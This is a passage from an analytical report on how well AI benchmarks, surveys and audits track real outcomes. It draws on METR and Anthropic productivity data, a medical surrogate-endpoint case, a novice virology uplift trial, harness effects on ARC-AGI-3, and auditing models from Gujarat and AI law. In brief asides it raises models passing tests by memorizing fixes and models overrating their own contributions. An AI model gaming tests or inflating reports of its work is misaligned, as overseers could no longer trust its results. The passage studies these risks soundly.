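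| Returning programmers, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero change. More seriously, METR considers the new data unreliable because of which programmers and tasks were left out. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

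For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI saves no time on five of them and cuts the other five to 2 hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 60. If the programmer submits only the five tasks on which AI doesn't help, the experiment will show no benefit. Selection on Arena makes models look better than they are, but here it probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made the problem worse.

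METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. Bowley warns that some people still quoted the study as proof of an 18% productivity gain. They had picked the more favorable of two estimates that METR did not trust.

### Surveys and the eightfold increase

Anthropic relied partly on its employees' impressions. In March 2026 it asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true effect to be somewhat smaller. METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that it provided little evidence for the report's conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to its coarse questions and their framing,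 and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

METR also ran its own survey. The median reported increase in speed was threefold, but the median reported increase in the value of people's work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR (2026) had expected speed to rise more than value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group surveyed, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. They may have underestimated their gains, but their answers show how much expectations can influence this kind of survey.

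Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models to estimate what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implied for research. He concluded that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good as before and does as much. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times the code is only four times the work. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, but his estimate is still far more cautious than assuming that eight times the code means eight times the research.

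### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as coding. Its scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

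Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated the work. The advisers who graded Vietnamese hamlets similarly judged a program they were helping to carry out. The ratings could be biased even if Anthropic never asked for a high number. A model might overestimate its own contribution, or agents might leave more written records than people do, so their work makes up more of the evidence.

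The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters because at least 64% of the work must be at AL3. If the raters became slightly more generous and moved one in ten of those tasks up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 32%. But to explain the whole increase since February, they would have had to move more than a quarter of all collaborative work up a level, so some real increase seems likely. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of the records without knowing which month they came from.

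Even an accurate index would not show how much Anthropic's research has sped up. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks because it does them better than people would, or because they are small experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. Anthropic does not claim that Claude can build its own successor. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

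Anthropic published less flattering figures alongside the index, including an estimate that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week in July. It plans to update its measures regularly and wants other developers to publish comparable ones. Regular updates would make it harder to publish only flattering figures, because readers would notice if a company dropped a figure after it got worse. Reporting how many projects were finished, and how many were still in use six months later, would also help readers judge what the extra code and experiments achieved.

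## Choosing an AI benchmark that tracks the outcome

Medical researchers also have to decide which quick measures to trust. Waiting to see how many patients die in a drug trial can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumor size. They call this stand-in a surrogate endpoint. In the late 1980s, a trial of heart drugs showed how badly a surrogate can mislead, and AI benchmarks can mislead in the same way.

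### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which a chamber contracts before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors feared extra beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm. Doctors had drugs that suppressed extra beats and expected these drugs to save lives.

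The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began to test this in 1987. Two years later, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because more people were dying on them than on a placebo. The 1991 results cover 1,498 heart attack survivors, followed for an average of 10 months. Of these, 755 took one of the two drugs and 743 took a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the risk of death from an irregular heartbeat was 3.6 times as high (1.7 to 7.9). A second trial, of the drug ethmozine, also ended early because of deaths, even though the drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended.

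An invented example shows why nobody could have predicted this from a correlation. Among untreated patients, 10% of those with many extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 5% of those with few. A drug then removes most of the extra beats in everyone who has many.

| Why patients with many extra beats die more often | Their risk of death on the drug |
|---|---|
| The extra beats kill them | 5% |
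| Scars on the heart cause both the extra beats and the deaths | 10% |
| Either of these, but the drug also triggers deadlier rhythms | 20% |

The untreated patients look the same in all three cases, so a surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome. A treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome. Researchers can learn whether it does only from trials that measure both effects, preferably with several different treatments.

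For an AI benchmark, the "treatment" is whatever a developer does to raise the score. Scores on almost any benchmark correlate with usefulness across a wide range of models, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. But this correlation does not show whether the next change that raises the score will make the model more useful. Suppose a company measures how three changes affect both a benchmark score and the share of customer requests its model resolves.

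| Change | Benchmark score | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +10 points | +8 points |
| More time to reason | +5 points | +4 points |
| Training on benchmark-style questions | +12 points | +1 point |

After the first two changes, the company would conclude that each point gained on the benchmark adds 0.8 points of resolved requests. It would then expect the extra training to add 9.6 points, but the training adds only 1. Whether the benchmark is a good surrogate for resolved requests therefore depends on how the company improves the model.

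*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for applying the trial's result to patients with other kinds of heart disease, for whom they had no direct evidence. Evidence for or against a benchmark is similarly limited to the models, users and kinds of change that someone has tested.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Few benchmarks come with this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its authors claimed.

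Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested term. Two developers who disagree about whether a harmless model should refuse or answer medical questions will also disagree about which model deserves the higher score.

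All the tasks in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of the tasks in another 27.0%, came from whatever data was at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model scores 73% on a benchmark of 500 tasks and another scores 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, assuming the tasks are a random sample and the two models' errors are unrelated. Under those assumptions, the 3-point lead could easily be luck.

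Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmarks measured what they were supposed to, and 31.2% compared their benchmarks with a more realistic setting. Such a comparison comes closest to medicine's test, though it may not show whether a gain on the benchmark leads to a gain in the realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer read 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. And a benchmark can be valid even if its paper never discusses validity.

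An easier check is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on several math benchmarks should agree to some degree (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of other skills (discriminant validity). If a math benchmark agrees just as well with a test of French grammar, it probably isn't measuring math in particular. This check can expose a bad benchmark, but it can't show that a good one predicts the outcome. Two heart monitors would have agreed that flecainide was suppressing extra beats, even though patients taking the drug died more often.

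Validity also depends on what people claim the score shows. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, an elementary math benchmark, generally valid as a test of school math, but they want more clarity from anyone who uses it to measure logical reasoning.

### From virology questions to the laboratory

Biology is one of the few fields where researchers have measured both a benchmark score and something close to the outcome. Governments and AI developers worry that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by a co-author of the laboratory trial described below. Developers still use the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives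 a new model's results on the 107 questions that don't require images, and calls the knowledge they test "risk-relevant".

But the threat depends on what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that modeled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

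| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the easiest core task, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

A difference of one person is weak evidence of AI's effect. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

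The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%.

The researchers later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, the AI group also had a higher completion rate. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. AI probably gave modest help, but the trial cannot establish how much.

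The trial did show that a high benchmark score was not enough to make novices succeed. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were much too high, but their ratio, 2.25, is within the trial's confidence interval.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark's questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Participants may also have used AI poorly, since 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image. But heavier users were not clearly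 more successful at growing cells.

Novices seem to gain much more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. The participants and tasks differed from those in the laboratory trial, but the contrast suggests that physical work accounts for much of the gap between the two results.

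These results don't establish what newer models can do. Participants began with the models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial is also a proxy for the danger that governments care about. It supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, but participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and a determined attacker could spend months learning. Nobody can run a trial of outbreaks, but Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to estimate how trial results relate to the risk of one. They thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices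 five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

The virology benchmark was more useful when models did badly on it. A model that can't explain why an experiment failed probably can't help a novice fix it, so a low score was some reassurance. A high score doesn't show that a model can help, because explaining the failure may not be enough. In its post, METR argues that scores on biology benchmarks in general can no longer rule out much, because models now outperform experts on most of them.

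### A score belongs to a model and its harness

Even a low score is reassuring only if the test lets the model use its abilities. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends partly on how many moves it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published the day the model launched in September 2026, gives two best scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

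The difference came mainly from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
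|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the history became too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support its explanation.

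News reports then compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this comparison itself. The apparent gain of 92.1 points falls to 54.9 when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37.2 points, about 40% of the gain, came with the change of harness and settings. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so a score near 100% doesn't show that Astra is the better model.

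Which harness to use depends on the decision. A researcher comparing models needs a common harness, although it may disadvantage a model whose developer trained it to rely on features it lacks. A company planning to use a model in a particular product should test it in that product. Someone assessing the risk of misuse should assume that attackers will build the best harness they can. The laboratory trial similarly measured AI models together with novices who had just learned to use them.

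### A procedure, applied to a coding benchmark

Before relying on a benchmark, it helps to write down six things:

1. The decision that the score will inform.
2. The outcome that the decision is supposed to improve.
3. The causal link, meaning why whatever raises the score should also improve the outcome.
4. The cheapest way to raise the score without improving the outcome.
5. A check that would reveal this.
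6. The condition for retiring the benchmark.

In 2025, before OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a software company might have considered using the benchmark to decide whether to let an AI model fix bugs and which model to buy. The outcome it wanted was for bugs to stay fixed while its programmers spent less time on them. OpenAI also used the benchmark to track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI. Because that is a different decision, a benchmark that suited OpenAI's purpose might not have suited the company's.

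*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) explains that researchers built the benchmark from code changes that had fixed a reported problem and that the project's maintainers had merged. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it, so a model that passes the tests has probably fixed the problem. But the company also needs its programmers to accept the code and the fix to last.

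METR (2026) checked whether maintainers would accept the code. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. At that rate, maintainers would accept about 30% of the attempts, as submitted, from a model that scores 60%. The share could be higher if models could revise their work after feedback, as programmers do, but they had no chance to do so in this study.

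That one-half is an average over several models. A grader's error rate can differ between models, so the company needs a separate figure for each model it might buy.

The easiest way to raise the score is to reproduce public fixes from memory. A model can also write code that passes the tests but ignores everything else the maintainers care about. To check for both, the company could take 50 recent bugs from its own private code, which the models are unlikely to have seen, and have each model try to fix them in the harness its staff will use. Its programmers would then judge the fixes without knowing which model wrote each one.

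Hiding the author matters because acceptance can depend on who submitted the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 proposed changes in which the author's earlier contact with the project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that merging was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards. Acceptance is therefore also a proxy, so the company should check again after three months whether the bugs have come back.

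Finally, the company should decide in advance when to stop using the benchmark. One sensible time is when the best model fails only about as many tasks as are faulty. In February 2026 the best model failed 19.1% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI had found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks. The failed and faulty tasks don't fully overlap, since models can pass some faulty ones, but there was clearly little left to measure. Applying this rule requires a good estimate of how many tasks are faulty, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated only 5% to 10%.

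Another condition would be that two successive upgrades raise the score without increasing the share of acceptable fixes. The company can apply this condition without knowing anything about the benchmark's faults. The company should also keep using its own 50-bug check, replacing the bugs as they age, instead of moving to the next popular benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, after about five months.

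### When outcome measures are slow and costly

Developers can reasonably object that they don't have time to measure outcomes. Preparing and running the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Money seems to be less of an obstacle. METR's post puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. A developer can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but it becomes much less useful for ruling out risk once models beat the experts, which often happens within months. The post argues that the main shortage is of people who can run such trials well.

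It proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict how well novices do in the laboratory. If scores rise by 20 points between two trials but novices do no better, developers should worry less about the next 20-point rise.

But the trials would have to be more informative than this one. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 12%. Adding participants is expensive, so it may be better to choose tasks that more people can finish, or to plan from the start to measure how far each person gets.

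Many outcome checks take much less work. If a programmer needs 20 minutes to judge a bug fix, judging 50 takes about 17 hours. If half are acceptable, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. That is too wide to separate two similar models, but narrow enough to show that a model that scores 80% on a benchmark produces far fewer acceptable fixes than its score suggests.

Relying on twice-yearly trials also assumes that the developer can respond to the problems they find. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a trial. But it cannot take back the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, once it has published them, so it needs the outcome evidence before publishing, even if that takes a long time.

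## Auditing the numbers: who tests, with what access, and who pays

Companies usually choose and pay the people who check their numbers. A listed company hires its own financial auditor, and a factory often hires its own pollution inspector. Auditors and inspectors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists took this choice away from about half the factories in a study and measured the effect on audits and pollution. AI developers still mostly decide who tests their models, although laws and promises from 2026 may change some of the terms.

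### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler's exhaust, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant picked and paid the auditor. The rules looked strict on paper. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

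Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the work cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

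The economists and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
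- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise rechecks at plants under the old system. The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

| | According to the auditors | According to the rechecks | Gap |
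|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, false readings clustered just below the limit, as the English ambulance times did. For particles in boiler exhaust, 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' readings and 14% of the rechecks fell in that range, so some auditors were still making up numbers.

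Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network J-PAL, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That slightly overstates the result, because the drop was clear only for water. The estimated drop for air was small enough to be due to chance. The average drop also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard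 deviations if the most extreme readings are capped at a lower value.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they were less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed plants' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

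Every plant in the new system got all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Two results hint at the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors at plants under the old system also reported more accurately after a surprise recheck. But the researchers did not randomize either of these, and they suspect that the changes depend on each other. For example, an auditor whom nobody rechecks can take a higher fee and keep inventing readings, and random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

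In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price. The money comes from the plant again, but the plant can't use it to reward a favorable report.

### A magazine that buys what it tests

A tester can also work without the company's cooperation. The American magazine *Consumer Reports*, published by the nonprofit Consumers Union, buys the products it tests from ordinary stores, so a manufacturer can't send it a specially prepared sample. This makes its tests independent, but two disputes show that an independent test can still be unsound, or at least hard to defend.

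In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small SUV, "Not Acceptable" because it tipped up when a driver swerved as if to avoid an obstacle. Suzuki said that the car got through the standard course 37 times without tipping, and that the magazine then changed the course (The Auto Channel, 2002). Suzuki sued for $60 million in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*.

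A judge threw the case out in 2000 for lack of evidence. Two years later an appeals court revived it, holding that Suzuki had enough evidence of test-rigging to put before a jury. The two sides settled in July 2004, before trial. *This Day In History* records that neither side paid the other and that the magazine conceded only that readers might have misunderstood its statement that the car "easily" rolls over. Consumers Union stood by the test and did not retract its claims.

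No court ever decided whether the magazine had rigged the test. Changing the course does not prove rigging, because a harder maneuver may reveal a danger that the usual one misses. But a tester who changes a test after seeing the results invites suspicion, and must run competing cars through the new version before comparing them. Jalopnik's *Why Suzuki Took Consumer Reports To Court Over Its Testing* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, criticized the magazine for using a human driver, who may steer differently each time. NHTSA uses robots.

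The other dispute ended much faster. On January 4, 2007, the magazine reported that 10 of 12 infant car seats gave poor protection in crashes. It withdrew the report two weeks later, after NHTSA reviewed the magazine's test procedures and found that the side-impact tests represented a collision at more than 70 miles an hour, about twice the speed the magazine had claimed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2007) explains the mistake. A car hit from the side does not reach the speed of the car that hit it. In the regulator's standard side crash, the seat would accelerate to only 18 or 19 miles an hour, but the magazine's outside laboratory accelerated it to about twice that. The result frightened many parents, though the magazine had no financial reason to want it.

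NHTSA could find the error because the magazine's own data included the speed. Marco (2007), in *Consumer Reports*, quotes a statement from NHTSA's administrator saying that the data showed the error. The Samurai argument lasted 16 years, partly because nobody can repeat a driver's swerve exactly. When the magazine introduced a new infant-seat test in 2014, it consulted outside safety experts and published a full description of the protocol (Consumer Reports, *New test methodology for evaluating infant child car seats*, 2014).

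### How many records to recheck

Gujarat's colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings, but that is enough to make repeated cheating risky. An auditor who invents readings at ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a recheck, has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding every recheck.

A similar calculation tells an auditor how many records to sample. Suppose that 5% of a company's records are false. One record chosen at random is honest with probability 0.95, and 60 records are all honest with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

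1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Sixty records are enough whether the company has 10,000 or 10 million, but not if false records are rarer.

| Share of records that are false | Chance of finding one in 60 | Chance of finding one in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

A sample of 60 can reveal that some records are false, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many. If 3 of the 60 are false, the best estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. The formula also holds only if the auditor recognizes every false record. If half of them look genuine, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 60 falls from 95% to 78%.

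The choice of records has to be random as well. If all the false records come from one of the company's 20 offices, an auditor who saves on travel by checking 20 records at each of three offices has only a 15% chance of visiting that office. Sampling existing records also can't reveal records that were never made. An auditor who checked the official waiting list at the Phoenix veterans' hospital could have confirmed every entry without learning about the veterans missing from it.

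When AI evaluators sample only the test runs that a developer hands over, they may miss runs the developer left out. They need a list of every run, including abandoned ones, and have to draw the sample themselves. Even a perfect sample shows only that the scores are accurate, and an accurate score can still be a poor guide to what a model will do for its users.

### Who owned the questions in FrontierMath

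Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the announcement but got it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024.

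OpenAI advertised that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model. In a footnote to a new version of its paper, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support". According to a forum post cited by The Decoder, the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems still did not know about OpenAI's involvement.

In January 2025 the public learned that, besides funding FrontierMath, OpenAI had commissioned 300 of its problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Epoch also admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. Its contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

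None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. OpenAI had good reason to want a clean test, since it needs to know how good its own models are. But an outsider had no way to check, because OpenAI had run the test itself and could see the answers. A rival's model would have been tested on the same problems without that advantage.

Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This set did not yet exist at the time, as the forum user bruce pointed out (*bruce's Shortform*). It is also rather small, so a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would typically score anywhere between 13% and 37% on it. The holdout could expose a model that had memorized most of the other answers, but it would probably miss one that had gained only a few points. Epoch now states on its results page that OpenAI funded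 the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*).

### Which model, which records, and who may publish

A magazine that buys a car seat gets the same seat as any parent. An AI evaluator can similarly pay for a model through the public service, using an account the developer can't recognize. This tests what customers get. But it is possible only after release, and the service's safety filters may hide what the model could do without them.

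To learn about a model's dangers before release, an evaluator needs the developer's help to get an early version with the filters off. It would make sense to also buy the released version and repeat part of the early test on it. If the results differ by more than chance allows, the developer has released a different model or changed the software around it. An exact recheck requires the developer to keep a copy of the version the evaluator tested. Being able to keep such a copy makes auditing AI easier in one way than auditing a factory, whose pollution may really have changed in the ten days before a recheck.

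Evaluators also need the transcripts to check for cheating, and permission to publish their findings and say who paid for the work. Epoch could publish any model's score on FrontierMath, but for a while it could not name its sponsor. Even an evaluator who takes no money may hesitate to publish bad results if the developer decides who gets early access to the next model. The Gujarat auditors had much the same problem, because they feared losing clients.

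In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the company promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Embedded evaluators can see early versions and internal records that customers can't. But Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's affairs, and the American advisers who graded Vietnamese hamlets relied heavily on the officials they worked with. How useful the promise is will depend on who chooses the evaluators, how long they stay, and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

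### What the new audit laws require

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill, SB 315, had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

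The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires such a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and assess its internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to test a model or repeat any of the developer's tests.

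The developer also sets the thresholds in its framework, so it could pass by setting them too high and sticking to them. An auditor might still have to check some test results, because the same part of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban could cover a false claim that a model can't help people make a virus, but probably not an inflated coding score. Statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

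On the auditor's independence, Illinois is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| What the fee could depend on | The findings | Accuracy, in the second year | Not the findings |
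| Rechecks by a second auditor | None as a rule | 20% of readings | Not required |

Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The ban on paying for a particular result is also useful, but it can't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year.

The auditor gets access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. It may also redact the copy it sends to the state. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing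 state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

California started instead with the auditors. Ramos reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits. An earlier version of AB 1405 covered only audits that another state law required (California Assembly's *AB 1405*). Under that definition, the registry would govern who may carry out a required audit but would not require any developer to have one.

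Later that month, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that disregards its auditor's findings risks mainly embarrassment.

### Security, cost and secrecy

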